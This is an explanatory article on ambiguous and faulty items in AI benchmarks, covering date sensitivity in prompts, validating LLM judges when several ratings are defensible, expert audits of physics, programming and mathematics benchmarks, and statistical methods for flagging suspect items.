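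One item asked for the solutions of x² + 1 = 0 in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. With 12 February 2025 in the system prompt, Llama 3.2 3B correctly answered x = 1. With 10 February, it answered that there was no solution. The right answer doesn't depend on the date, so the second response is a model error. Results like this show that models are sensitive to irrelevant text, but they don't show that the questions were ambiguous or how often a missing date changes the right answer.

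This sensitivity can still mislead someone testing a repaired question. If they reword it and rerun it the next day, the answer may change because of the date alone. Zahran and colleagues checked eleven widely used evaluation tools and found that none fixed the date by default. They also read 16 papers that used models whose standard software inserts the current date, and none reported which date the prompts contained.

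When the right answer does depend on the date, the system prompt may be a poor place to state it. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested this with questions about places affected by Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform. Eight models gave fewer purely outdated answers when the question began with "as of" and a date than when the system prompt contained today's date. The difference was 74 points for GPT-6, but for one model it was small enough that it could be due to chance.

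A wrong date in the system prompt can also turn correct answers into outdated ones. With a plain system prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 gave only the old answer for 6% of one group of places. When the system prompt gave the date as 1 January 2025, before the reform, it did so for at least 80%.

### What to state and where to record it

A benchmark author can check each item in the following order.

1. Answer the question for different dates, places, versions, units and definitions. Only material details need stating. For dates, *Shared Doubt* (2026) has a useful test. It counts a question as time-sensitive if the answer depends on a current role, ranking, population, record or version, or on a word such as "latest". Questions about completed events usually need no date.
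2. Put the missing details in the question, using as few words as possible. "As of 1 July 2026" is enough for many questions, and a programming task can name the library version, as those in GitChameleon 2.0 do.
3. Ask someone who hasn't seen the key to answer the new version and look for other readings. If a language model did the rewriting, check any facts it added. In *ViAdminShift*, an automatic rewriter inserted the old province into 7 of 80 questions about places that the reform had affected.
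4. Store the same details with the answer key, along with its source and the date when someone last checked it. Graders should see the details too.
5. Save the complete prompt from every run, including the system prompt. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend removing the date from it where possible, or else fixing the date and reporting it. A fixed date should match the date for which the key is correct.
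6. Try the item on several models and read the description again if they all fail in the same way.

The last step can find gaps that the author has missed. *TestJack* (2026) judged 29 of the 113 tasks in the programming benchmark DeepSWE to be underspecified, even though the benchmark's authors had written the descriptions from scratch and reviewed them. Two of these tasks each had an extra test that accepted the reference solution but rejected every model's solution, and neither test had found a real defect. A shared weakness can also make every model fail a test, so the author has to check whether the description asked for what the test requires.

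As a rule, the question should state what the asker would already know and leave out what the model is supposed to work out. People know which country they live in and which version of a program they have installed, so the question should include those details. But someone who asks about the King of Siam during the sixth deadliest attack wants the model to identify the attack, so naming it would remove part of the task.

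Real users don't always follow this rule. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) examined a benchmark in which models read a report of a software problem and find the files that need changing. Of the 199 reports, 63 already named at least one of those files. Such reports are realistic and were almost as common in a comparison set, but they make the search easier, so the audit left them out when it compared the two sets.

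Adding the missing detail also defeats the purpose of an item that tests whether a model notices the gap. For these items, the author can keep both versions and report their scores separately. If a model answers 30 June when the date is written "1 May 2026", but picks one reading of "05/01/2026" without saying so, it can do the arithmetic but hasn't warned the user about the ambiguity.

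## Checking graders when two verdicts are defensible

Even when a question is clear, the grading instruction can be ambiguous. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a program and gets working code with no explanation. An LLM judge is then asked, "Is this response helpful?" A programmer in a hurry would probably say yes, while a student who wanted to learn might say no. Both verdicts are defensible because the instruction doesn't specify whose needs count.

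Evaluators usually check a judge by comparing its ratings with people's. Several people rate each response, their most common rating becomes the gold label, and the judge's score is how often it matches that label. This check assumes that each response has one right rating, just as an answer key assumes that each question has one right answer.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas et al., 2025) uses the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where a rater could reasonably give an item more than one rating. Missing context can cause it, as can a vague term such as "toxic" or "relevant". A single person may find both ratings reasonable, so it is different from disagreement among raters. A majority vote can't show it if each person had to choose only one rating.

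### Picking one rating or every reasonable one

Raters pick one option in a forced choice, but pick every option that could reasonably apply when giving a response set. Suppose 100 people rate whether a comment is toxic. Of these, 40 accept only No, 20 accept only Yes and 40 accept both. When forced to choose, 36 of the 40 who accept both pick No.

| Answers the rater accepts | Raters | Pick Yes when forced | Pick No when forced |
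|---|---|---|---|
| Only No | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Only Yes | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Both | 40 | 4 | 36 |
| Total | 100 | 24 | 76 |

Yes gets 24% of the forced choices, although 60% of the raters find it reasonable.

Suppose an LLM judge rates the comment 100 times and accepts each answer, or both, as often as people do, but picks Yes nine times in ten when it accepts both. Its forced choices are then 56% Yes. Because the gold label is No and the judge's most common rating is Yes, the judge fails the standard check. Another judge never accepts both answers, and picks Yes 24 times and No 76 times. It matches people's forced choices perfectly, but accepts Yes less than half as often as they do.

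The difference affects decisions. A forum might hide any comment that at least half of its raters could reasonably call toxic. It would hide this comment if it used the response sets from people or from the judge that failed the check, but not if it used those from the judge that passed.

Guerdan and colleagues argue that whoever uses the ratings should decide how to treat such comments. A moderator may want to hide doubtful cases regardless of how raters break ties. But forced choices record which answer people prefer when they accept both, and response sets do not. An evaluator who wants to know the more natural reading could use the table, where 36 of the 40 people who accepted both answers chose No.

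### Interpretation, slips and tie-breaking

The study separates three influences on a forced choice: which answers people find reasonable, the slips they make, and how they choose when they accept several answers. For one item,

O = F × E × θ*.

- θ* (theta) lists the share of raters who would give each response set if they made no slips. In the example, it is 0.4 for only No, 0.2 for only Yes and 0.4 for both.
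- E is a table of error rates. Each entry is the probability that a rater whose considered response set is one set reports another, for example through inattention.
- F is a table of tie-breaking rates. Each entry is the probability that a rater with a given response set picks a given option when forced. For raters who accept both answers, the entries are 0.9 for No and 0.1 for Yes.
- O lists the share of forced choices that each option receives.

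Without slips, E changes nothing, and the share of Yes is

O(Yes) = 0 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.24.

Suppose one in 20 of the raters who accept only one answer records the other by mistake. Two people then move from No to Yes and one moves from Yes to No, so Yes rises from 24% to 25%. If instead nobody makes a mistake, but the raters who accept both answers split evenly between them, Yes rises from 24% to 40%. In this example, how raters choose between two acceptable answers affects the result much more than carelessness does, and removing careless raters would barely change it.

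Response sets need a different summary, because one rater can support several options:

Ω = Λ × θ*.

Λ (lambda) is a table of ones and zeros showing which options each response set contains. Ω (omega) gives the share of raters who accept each option. Here Ω(Yes) is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 and Ω(No) is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. These shares can add up to more than 1 because a rater can accept both options.

Forced choices alone don't determine Ω. The same 24% would result if 24 people accepted only Yes and 76 accepted only No. Collecting more forced choices would make the 24% estimate more precise but wouldn't show which explanation was right. Even knowing that people break ties nine to one wouldn't be enough, because several mixtures of the three response sets would still produce the 24%.

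Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model, forced choices determine the response sets only when the task is fully specified, meaning the instructions leave each rater exactly one permitted option. A yes-or-no task can meet this condition by adding a "Maybe" option that raters must use whenever both answers are reasonable. In the example, the result would be 40 No, 20 Yes and 40 Maybe. The instructions have to define "Maybe" carefully, since raters might otherwise use it when they don't know the answer.

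If the evaluator already has forced choices, one more number can fill the gap in a yes-or-no task. Let β (beta) be the probability that someone who picked No also finds Yes reasonable. Then

Ω(Yes) = O(Yes) + β × O(No).

In the example, 36 of the 76 people who picked No also accept Yes, so β is about 0.47 and the formula gives 0.24 + 0.36 = 0.60. Evaluators can estimate β by asking a small group of raters for both a forced choice and a response set.

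### How much worse the chosen judge performed

In the final version of their study, published at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, Guerdan and colleagues compared nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks. In the worst case, the judge chosen by standard validation performed 31% worse than the judge chosen with response sets.

A draft from August 2025, which covered eight models, describes the method in detail. The tasks included rating the toxicity of comments, the fluency and factual consistency of summaries, and whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers ran each judge ten times per item to estimate its forced choices and response sets. They then ranked the judges with several measures of agreement with people and tested how well the top-ranked judge did two jobs:

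- **Filtering:** an item counts as positive, for example toxic, if Ω for that option is at least a threshold τ (tau). The score is the share of items on which the judge and people reach the same decision.
- **Estimating prevalence:** the error is the share of items that the judge counts as positive minus the share that people count as positive.

The judges broke ties very differently. On the fluency task, β is the chance that a model that rated a summary "not fluent" would also have accepted "fluent", and estimates ranged from 0.1 for one model to 0.53 for another. A check based on forced choices can mistake this difference in tie-breaking for a difference in judgment.

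On the draft's toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of eight judges when scored by forced choices, and Mistral Small ranked seventh. When scored by response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's filtering decisions matched people's 30% less well than Mistral Small's did. But the researchers had selected comments on which raters often disagreed, so the gap would probably be smaller on a typical set. In an example that Guerdan and colleagues published with the study's code, the best judge was OpenAI's o3-mini, which ranked fourth by forced choices.

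On one of the sentence tasks, a common agreement measure and the prevalence test ranked the same judge first. But on the fluency task, one measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo first, even though its estimate of the share of fluent summaries was 28 percentage points further off than the best judge's. This happened even under the assumption that people's forced choices left out no second answers, because the judges' forced choices still left some out.

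These results depend on assumed human response sets. The existing datasets contained only people's forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues constructed the response sets by trying different values of β. They took the range of values from the language models and applied the same β to every item in a task. The experiment therefore shows that a ranking of judges can change if people often find two ratings reasonable, but not how often they do.

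The comparison also favours response sets. The researchers calculated both the filtering and the prevalence results from Ω, so a measure that compares the judge's Ω with people's should be good at finding the best judge. This is fair if users want decisions based on every reasonable rating. If they want the rating that most people would choose when allowed only one, the standard check measures the right thing.

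### Collecting ratings for a fairer check

Guerdan and colleagues recommend fully specifying the task where possible and collecting response sets otherwise. They compare the two Ω lists by mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between corresponding entries. In the toxicity example, the judge whose response sets match people's has an error of zero, even though its forced choices differ from theirs.

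For existing forced-choice data, the researchers suggest collecting a small extra sample in which raters give both a forced choice and a response set for each item. In their tests, this worked almost as well as having response sets for every item. The draft gives the sample size as 100 pairs in one place and 200 in another. The researchers had no human response sets, so they simulated these pairs too, and a real sample might be less reliable if β varies widely between items.

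Evaluators who can't collect new ratings have no clearly best measure. The draft recommends KL divergence in one direction, but a caption in its appendix favours the opposite direction. The page for the study's code instead recommends Jensen-Shannon divergence, which treats the two distributions alike, although the draft had called it unreliable. All these measures use forced choices, so none can recover the missing answers. Evaluators can still try several values of β to see whether the ranking of judges changes.

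Response sets take more work on longer scales. A five-point scale has 31 possible response sets, and the researchers reduced theirs to two categories because some items had only eight human ratings. They expect yes-or-no questions to be easier, since raters no longer have to choose between tied answers. The method doesn't cover continuous scores, such as a factuality rating from 1 to 100.

Language models may accept too many options, as they did when Zuo and colleagues asked them to justify labels. An evaluator should therefore compare the options a model judge accepts with those people accept, rather than assume the judge's are all reasonable. Asking people for their reasons can help identify slips in their ratings.

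A judge can also give different ratings when it sees the same prompt again. *Rating Roulette* (2025) tested judges on yes-or-no ratings of summaries, ratings from 1 to 5, and comparisons of two conversations, and found low agreement between repeated runs of the same prompt. A single run is therefore weak evidence that a judge disagrees with people. Repeated runs show how unstable the ratings are, but they don't show whether a judge that switches between Yes and No accepts both answers or is making random errors. To find out, the evaluator also needs to ask the judge for response sets.

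### When a wrong answer matches its evidence

Judges of factual answers face a similar problem when the data behind an answer has an unclear label. Yadav and colleagues had GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.8 27B answer 18 questions about Indian mutual funds, each in one precise and two vague wordings. A lookup tool gave the models a single figure for each question, under a name that left unclear exactly what it measured. The researchers sorted the 162 answers as follows.

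| Type of answer | Number |
|---|---|
| Mislabelled figure | 44 |
| Silent reading | 52 |
| Acceptable: right, pointed out the gap, or asked the user | 61 |
| Confused dates | 5 |

A mislabelled figure is a real number with the wrong description. For example, the ambiguous "growth" field held the change in total value, but GPT-4.1 reported it as the net amount investors had paid in.

Such an error can reverse a conclusion. One question was whether funds that invest in large companies had beaten the Nifty 50, an index of fifty large Indian companies. The funds had returned 8.2% and the tool gave 7.6% for the index, so all nine answers were yes. But the 7.6% left out dividends. India's regulator requires such comparisons to use the version of the index that includes reinvested dividends, which had returned 8.9%.

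Checking whether the evidence supports an answer doesn't catch these errors, because the number is in the evidence and the error is in how it relates to the question. In exploratory tests with questions about monthly investments, a simple program that checked whether every percentage in an answer appeared in the data passed 31 of 35 misleading answers.

Yadav and colleagues then asked GPT-6.1 Sol to judge the 162 answers. They varied whether they told it the intended reading and whether they gave it the data along with a short description of what each field measured. The descriptions came from the original records and didn't refer to the question.

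| Knew the intended reading | Information besides the question | Mislabelled figures named (of 44) | Wrong answers passed (of 96) | Acceptable answers rejected (of 61) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | none | 14 | 18 | 15 |
| Yes | data | 17 | 43 | 15 |
| Yes | data and descriptions | 40 | 0 | 23 |
| No | data | 23 | 53 | 15 |
| No | data and descriptions | 40 | 42 | 17 |

Giving the judge only the data hardly helped it name mislabelled figures, and it passed more wrong answers than before. It may have treated a matching number as a sign that the answer was right. The evidence that it became more lenient overall is weak, because its verdicts became more lenient on seven questions but stricter on three.

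The field descriptions made a much larger difference. Once "growth" was described as a change in total value, the judge could compare that with the user's request for the net amount paid in. It identified 40 of the 44 mislabelled figures, whether or not it was given the intended reading.

Silent readings were harder to catch. When the judge had the descriptions of the data but not the intended reading, it passed 42 of the 52. All 52 were answers to vague questions, so neither the question nor the data contradicted them, and no description of the data could show what the user meant. With the intended reading, the judge passed none, but its instructions had also changed, which may explain part of the difference.

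Whether those 42 verdicts were mistakes depends on the scoring rule. Without the intended reading, the judge was instructed to decide whether the response "answers the question as asked". The judge was right to pass an answer that fits any legitimate reading if that is enough to earn credit, but should have rejected it if the response also has to state its reading.

The number of silent readings may also be too high. The researchers counted an answer as wrong if it said what the figure measured but didn't mention the alternative, and the stated-reading rule would accept some of those answers. Language models also had trouble telling silent readings from mislabelled figures. One model reclassified 10 of 15 silent readings as mislabelled figures, although a person trained in finance left all 15 unchanged.

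The descriptions made the judge reject more acceptable answers. When the judge had the intended reading, rejections rose from 15 to 23 of the 61 acceptable answers, or from 25% to 38%. Without the intended reading, they rose only from 15 to 17. A service that released every answer accepted by a judge with the descriptions but not the intended reading would have released 44 acceptable answers and 42 silent readings. A real service would probably release fewer silent readings per acceptable answer, because the experiment used unclear data to provoke errors.

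Yadav and colleagues suggest two ways to catch silent readings but tested neither. One is to have the judge apply the stated-reading rule. The other is to give the judge a reference answer for each reading, which is practical for fund returns because a program can calculate the answers from published prices. The judge could then identify which reading an answer fits, but its instructions would still have to specify whether an answer passes if it doesn't state its reading. Evaluators should test either version without telling the judge the intended reading, since a judge in a live service wouldn't know it.

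## Expert audits of answers marked wrong

When a benchmark's scores look too low, experts can review the answers that its grader rejected. In several audits from 2025 and 2026, they found that the test caused more of these failures than the model did. But most of these audits covered only failed answers, so faulty questions that the model had passed stayed in the benchmark.

### How physicists reviewed 250 failures

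Ansari and colleagues, a team led from Yale University, audited six physics benchmarks in September 2026 because the low scores on some of them didn't match physicists' experience of using the models. For four of the benchmarks, they reviewed only questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed. The model had up to five attempts at each question from PHYBench and HLE-Physics (the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam), and one at each question from PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics. The graders rejected every attempt at 250 of the 502 questions.

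Physics PhD students reviewed those 250 cases, choosing areas they knew. For each case, they saw the question, the reference solution, one of the model's responses and a preliminary review written by an AI system. They judged the question and the reference solution before judging the response.

Physics questions often leave conventions unstated, but a missing convention counted against the benchmark only if the answer depended on it and a reader couldn't infer it from the question.

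One problem that failed this test comes from CritPt, a benchmark of research-level challenges. The task is to find the lowest energy of the Kitaev honeycomb model, a theoretical grid of interacting spins, with the strength of each interaction set to 1. The question omits the formula for the energy, which some physicists write with Pauli matrices, σ, and others with spin operators, S = σ/2. Each term multiplies two of these operators, so the two conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four. The auditor fixed the question by adding the formula.

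Grader errors were usually simpler. One PRISM-Physics question asks for a diver's speed at depth x. The model's answer had the exponent −bx/m, while the key had −(b/m)x, which is equivalent. The rest of the answer also matched the key, but the response scored zero.

| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | Benchmark error | Grader error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
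| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

The last three benchmarks in the table draw on published exercises and exams. Of their 152 reviewed failures, 148 were not the model's fault.

The audit also confirmed some real mistakes. One question asked for the sum of three symmetry factors. In all four attempts, GPT-5.6-Sol found the right factors (48, 16 and 128) but added their reciprocals instead. The question has only one reading, so this is a model error.

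Two students reviewed 196 of the 250 cases and disagreed about 56. In 34 of these disagreements, one student blamed the question or key and the other blamed the grader, so neither blamed the model. In the other 22, only one student blamed the model. A third review settled each disagreement. Even if all 22 had been model errors, the total would have been at most 34 of 250, so these disagreements can't overturn the main finding.

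Reviewers in *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), an audit of a benchmark for AI agents that process data, also agreed more often on whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault than on the exact cause.

### Why the physics scores rose

After the audit, Ansari and colleagues removed the faulty questions from these four benchmarks and reran the models with an LLM judge. The table shows GPT-5.6-Sol's average score over four attempts. The last column is each score multiplied by the number of questions, which gives the average number of answers the judge accepted per attempt.

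| Benchmark | Questions | Score | Accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% | 95.5 → 91.2 |
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5% → 90.2% | 26.5 → 78.5 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0% → 94.6% | 13.0 → 70.0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0% → 92.1% | 83.0 → 75.5 |

On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, the number of accepted answers rose steeply because the new judge recognised equivalent formulas. On HLE-Physics and UGPhysics, the number of accepted answers fell slightly, and scores rose only because there were fewer questions.

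The selection of remaining questions also made a high score likely for GPT-5.6-Sol, because it had passed 104 of the 116 left in HLE-Physics at least once in the run that determined which questions to audit. The selection may also favour GPT-5.6-Sol over other models, because nobody checked the questions that it had passed and they had failed. Its lead over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on HLE-Physics grew from 0.3 to 3 points, though chance could explain a change of that size.

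For the other two benchmarks, specialists reviewed every question in the audited set, whether or not the model had failed it. They found faults in 30 of the 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory, and in 21 of the 56 CritPt challenges they had the expertise to review. They repaired all but three of these questions instead of removing them. GPT-5.6-Sol's score on CMT-Benchmark then rose from 61.0% to 87.2%, with the same grader and one fewer question.

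Unclear wording explains little of the rise in the model's CritPt score after the audit. The model's published score was 32.3% on all 70 challenges. On the 56 audited ones, with their original wording, it scored 82.6% against solutions that the auditors had worked out themselves. Repairing 19 questions and removing two raised this to 87.5%. The official solutions are secret, so the auditors couldn't tell where their grades differed from the official ones.

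### Programming tasks and the surrounding code

In a programming task, the existing code can supply a detail that the description leaves out. OpenAI had to allow for this when it audited SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of 731 public tasks in which a model adds a feature to an existing program. An automatic filter analyzed the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed these tasks in two ways.

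- **Agent review:** AI agents examined each task several times. They could read the program's files, run the tests and study how models had failed. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision, which was that 200 tasks were broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- **Human review:** five experienced software engineers examined each task. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark.

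Both percentages are out of all 731 tasks, but neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter did not flag. Any broken tasks among those would raise the total.

The agents needed the program's files to tell reasonable ambiguity from true underspecification. Suppose a task asks for a new date field without giving its format, and the program writes every other date with the year first. A competent programmer would do the same, so a model that chose another format would be at fault. But a task is underspecified if its hidden tests require a function name that appears in neither the description nor the code.

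Some tasks were misleading rather than ambiguous. One asked for a function that turns entries in a table of contents into text. Its description had only one reading, because it specified the output down to the spacing. The examples began with one space, but the hidden tests required two, so a model that followed the description exactly would fail.

Some tests, by contrast, checked so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers found this problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agent review found it in 4.1%. An audit of only failed answers can easily miss such faults, because the wrong solutions count as passes.

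OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. It withdrew the recommendation after the audit and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

### Repairing difficult exams

Correcting questions keeps more of a benchmark than removing them does. FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, belongs to the research organisation Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Version 2 followed in June, after human review, and addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026).

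The changelog supports that figure, since Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 147, or exactly 42%. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that scores rose for all the models but their ranking stayed similar. Epoch AI described the errors as "small but critical" without saying how many were ambiguities, so the 42% covers all faulty problems, not just ambiguous ones.

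Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. In the first stage, outside experts judged each question, answer and worked solution, and models attempted each question eight times. A second group of experts then made the decision. In the second stage, two independent teams proposed repairs for the faulty questions, and experts chose the final version.

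| Outcome | Questions |
|---|---|
| Correct as published | 668 |
| Revised | 1,143 |
| Uncertain | 689 |

Some of the 1,143 revised questions had errors only in the worked solution, which graders don't use, so the number overstates how many grades could have been wrong. GPT-5.2's score on the full set of text questions rose from 33.4% to 43.3%, and most other models gained 8 to 10 points. On questions whose wording or answer had changed, its score rose from 14.4% to 52.5%.

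Wrong answer keys were more common than faulty questions, but in some subjects the reviewers often couldn't reach a verdict on either. Among the physics questions that failed the first stage, they judged no more than 30% of the problem statements valid, and no more than 30% of the answers, and were unsure about most of the rest. The "uncertain" category is useful because auditors can record a case they can't settle without blaming the model or the question.

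An audit can also replace one defensible answer with another. One question was about speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes text and a target model accepts or rejects it. The task was to say how often the target would accept the draft's proposals if both were the same model. The original answer was "slightly less than always", because of small numerical differences on real hardware. The revised answer is "always", which is true of the algorithm in theory. The original answer was defensible if the question was about a running program, and adding "in theory" to the question would have been a safer fix.

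Repairs can also introduce new ambiguities. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (Zhang, 2026) changed 106 of the 1,082 entries in a benchmark of questions about long documents. One question asked for a company's "total debt" without specifying whether to include leases. The first repair added "all debt plus all lease liabilities", but "all debt" could then include a small loan mentioned only in a note. The final version named the exact lines of the balance sheet.

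### Real mistakes on easy questions

Vendrow and colleagues found genuine model mistakes hidden among the label noise on easy tests. They had several models answer each question, then inspected every question where at least one answer was marked wrong. They corrected wrong keys and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or otherwise badly written. They called the revised tests "platinum benchmarks", meaning that a reliable model should be able to score 100%.

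The table shows four of the fifteen benchmarks, with the average number of mistakes per model before and after the revision.

| Benchmark | Questions before | Removed | Average mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (school mathematics) | 300 | 27 | 18.8 → 4.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 300 | 26 | 10.1 → 5.2 |
| SQuAD2.0 (reading) | 250 | 86 | 56.2 → 9.9 |
| Winograd WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 5 | 16.6 → 15.0 |

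Faulty items explained most of the mistakes on SVAMP and SQuAD2.0 but only about a tenth of those on Winograd WSC.

Vendrow and colleagues confirmed two of the mistakes by writing new questions of the same kind. When they asked which of two events happened second, three models named the first event more than 85% of the time. Another model, an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, divided 4,422 students by 6 seats per bus and got exactly 737 buses, then rounded up to 738. It repeated this error on about 20% of similar questions whose answer was a prime number. These models date from 2024, but the method still works, because a fault in the original question can't explain a failure that recurs on new, clearly worded ones.

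### Why auditing only failures raises the score

Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 items, and auditors remove 20 of the 40 failures as faulty. The score rises from 60% to 60/80, or 75%. If 12 of the passes rest on equally faulty items, those should go too, and the score is 48/68, or 70.6%. In general, if a benchmark has N items and the model passes p of them, with f faulty items among the failures and g among the passes, then

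corrected score = (p − g) / (N − f − g).

An audit that covers only failures sets g to zero without checking. The corrected score can then never be lower than the original one.

CMT-Benchmark shows that g can be large. GPT-5.6-Sol passed an average of 30.5 of the 50 original questions per attempt, but the auditors found only 20 of the 50 sound. At least 10.5 of the accepted answers, about a third, were therefore to faulty questions. The model may have guessed a missing convention or matched a wrong answer key. The auditors found these questions because they reviewed the whole benchmark.

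Items that models fail also tend to have more labelling errors than items they pass. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) studied ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs that people have relabelled twice. Of the images that all 66 image classifiers got wrong, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. But these images were so few that they contained only about a fifth of the wrong labels. Checking them is therefore an efficient way to find errors, but it doesn't give a good estimate of how common errors are.

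Medical researchers call this discrepancy analysis or discrepant resolution. They compare a new diagnostic test with an imperfect older one and retest only the patients on whom the two disagree. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, report that experts typically advise against this because it gives biased estimates. The US Food and Drug Administration also warns about it in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*. One proposed improvement is to also retest some of the patients on whom the tests agree, but Umemneku Chikere and colleagues say researchers still need to study whether this removes enough of the bias.

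Benchmark auditors can likewise check a random sample of passes. In the example, they might check 20 of the 60 passes and find four faulty items, for an estimate of 12 among all 60. Because the sample is small, the true number could plausibly be from about 5 to 24. The corrected score would then be between 64% and 73%, below the 75% found by auditing only the failures. Checking more passes would narrow the range.

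Auditing wrong answers from several models also helps. Vendrow and colleagues inspected every question that any of their models failed, so they could catch faulty questions that some of the models had passed. They note that they would still miss an ambiguous question if every model chose the same reading as the answer key.

### What auditors see first

Auditors who have read the model's answer can easily find a reading of the question that would make it correct. Seeing the answer key first can make the question writer's reading look like the only one.

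One UGPhysics question shows how hard this is to judge. The question is whether an object on a spring can ever "return to the equilibrium position more quickly" when friction is below the level at which it would settle without overshooting. The answer in the key is no, but the model answered yes. With less friction, the object can reach the position sooner, but it then overshoots. The reviewer rejected the key and suggested the author might have meant "without overshoot". A reviewer who hadn't seen the model's answer might have taken "return" to mean "settle" and agreed with the key.

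The students who reviewed the 250 physics failures saw the model's response and the AI system's opinion along with the question. The specialists who reviewed CritPt and CMT-Benchmark had to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution. OpenAI's engineers judged each task from its description, tests and reference solution before they consulted the automatic analysis. They found more broken tasks than the agent review did, so auditors can find many faults without first seeing a model's output. But the two reviews differed in other ways, and neither study measured how much the order in which auditors saw the material changed their verdicts.

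### Models as auditors

Models can read tests and long solutions faster than people, and AI-assisted review found many of FrontierMath's errors. But a reviewing model may make the same mistakes as the model under test, or be biased toward its answers. These risks are greatest when models help write the new answer key.

In the second stage of *HLE-Verified*, some models proposed corrected answers after reading earlier models' responses. If this made a common wrong answer the new key, every model that gave it would score higher. Medical researchers call this problem incorporation bias, where the test under study helps set the standard it is compared with. Zhai and colleagues reduced the risk by leaving final decisions to human experts and by not treating agreement among models as proof. Their team includes developers of Alibaba's Qwen models, which were among those scored, but Qwen3-Max-Thinking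 gained 8.2 points, similar to the other models.

Models are less reliable at repairing questions than at flagging them. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) reviews an experiment in which three models rewrote questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The share of questions with at least two flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but 56% to 68% of the rewritten questions had new flaws. An automatic checker counted the flaws, so these figures are approximate.

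### An audit procedure

The following order reduces the effects of hindsight and of checking only failures.

1. **Choose the items.** Take all the failures, or a random sample of them, and add a random sample of passes. Don't tell the auditors which are which.
2. **Judge the item blind.** Show the auditor exactly what the model saw, including any files, but not the key or the response. The auditor answers the question or, if that would take too long, outlines a solution.
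3. **List the readings.** The auditor writes down every legitimate reading and the answer it gives, and notes whether the context rules any of them out. This list is fixed before the next step.
4. **Check the key.** The auditor compares the key with the list. If the key contains an answer that isn't there, the auditor finds out whether the key is wrong or the list is incomplete, and records any addition as a late one.
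5. **Read the response.** Hide the model's name. The auditor compares the response with the answer for each reading, then records one verdict on the item and another on the response.
6. **Get a second opinion.** Another auditor repeats steps 2 to 5 independently. A third settles disagreements, and the audit report states how many there were.
7. **Repair and rerun.** Correct the item if possible, have someone new read it, and run every model again. Publish the old and new scores on the same items, as well as the number of items removed.

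For "What date is 60 days after 05/01/2026?", the auditor would list both 6 March and 30 June, because the date could mean 5 January or 1 May. The auditor would then open the key, which contains only 30 June. If the auditor judges the item and the response separately, the audit can record both that the item is faulty and that a response of 5 July contains an arithmetic error.

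## Finding ambiguous and flawed items by statistics

Experts can't review every item in a benchmark with thousands of questions, but they can use statistics to choose which ones to check first. Some methods compare many models' results on an item. Others measure how much one model's answers vary when it gets the same question repeatedly.

### Items that strong models fail

A strong model should be more likely than a weak one to pass a sound item. If weak models pass an item that strong models fail, the answer key may be wrong, or the strong models may be answering a reading of the question that the key leaves out.

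Item response theory, a set of methods for analysing exams, expresses this as a formula. The probability that a model with ability θ (theta) passes an item is

P(pass) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The floor c is the pass rate of very weak models, for example ¼ if they guess among four options. The ceiling d is the pass rate of an extremely strong model, which should be close to 1. Researchers estimate these values from a table of which models passed which items.

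The example below uses a = 2 and c = ¼, and an ability of 0 is average.

| Item | Weak model (θ = −1) | Average model (θ = 0) | Strong model (θ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound (b = 0, d = 1) | 34% | 63% | 91% |
| Hard (b = 2, d = 1) | 25% | 26% | 34% |
| Suspect (b = 0, d = 0) | 22% | 13% | 3% |

The strong model usually fails the hard item but still passes it more often than the weak model does. On the suspect item, the pass rate falls as ability rises.

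Suppose the weak model passes an item and the other two fail it. The probability of that result is about 19% for the suspect item, 12% for the hard one and 1% for the sound one. Three models are therefore too few to tell a faulty item from a hard one.

### Audits based on many models' results

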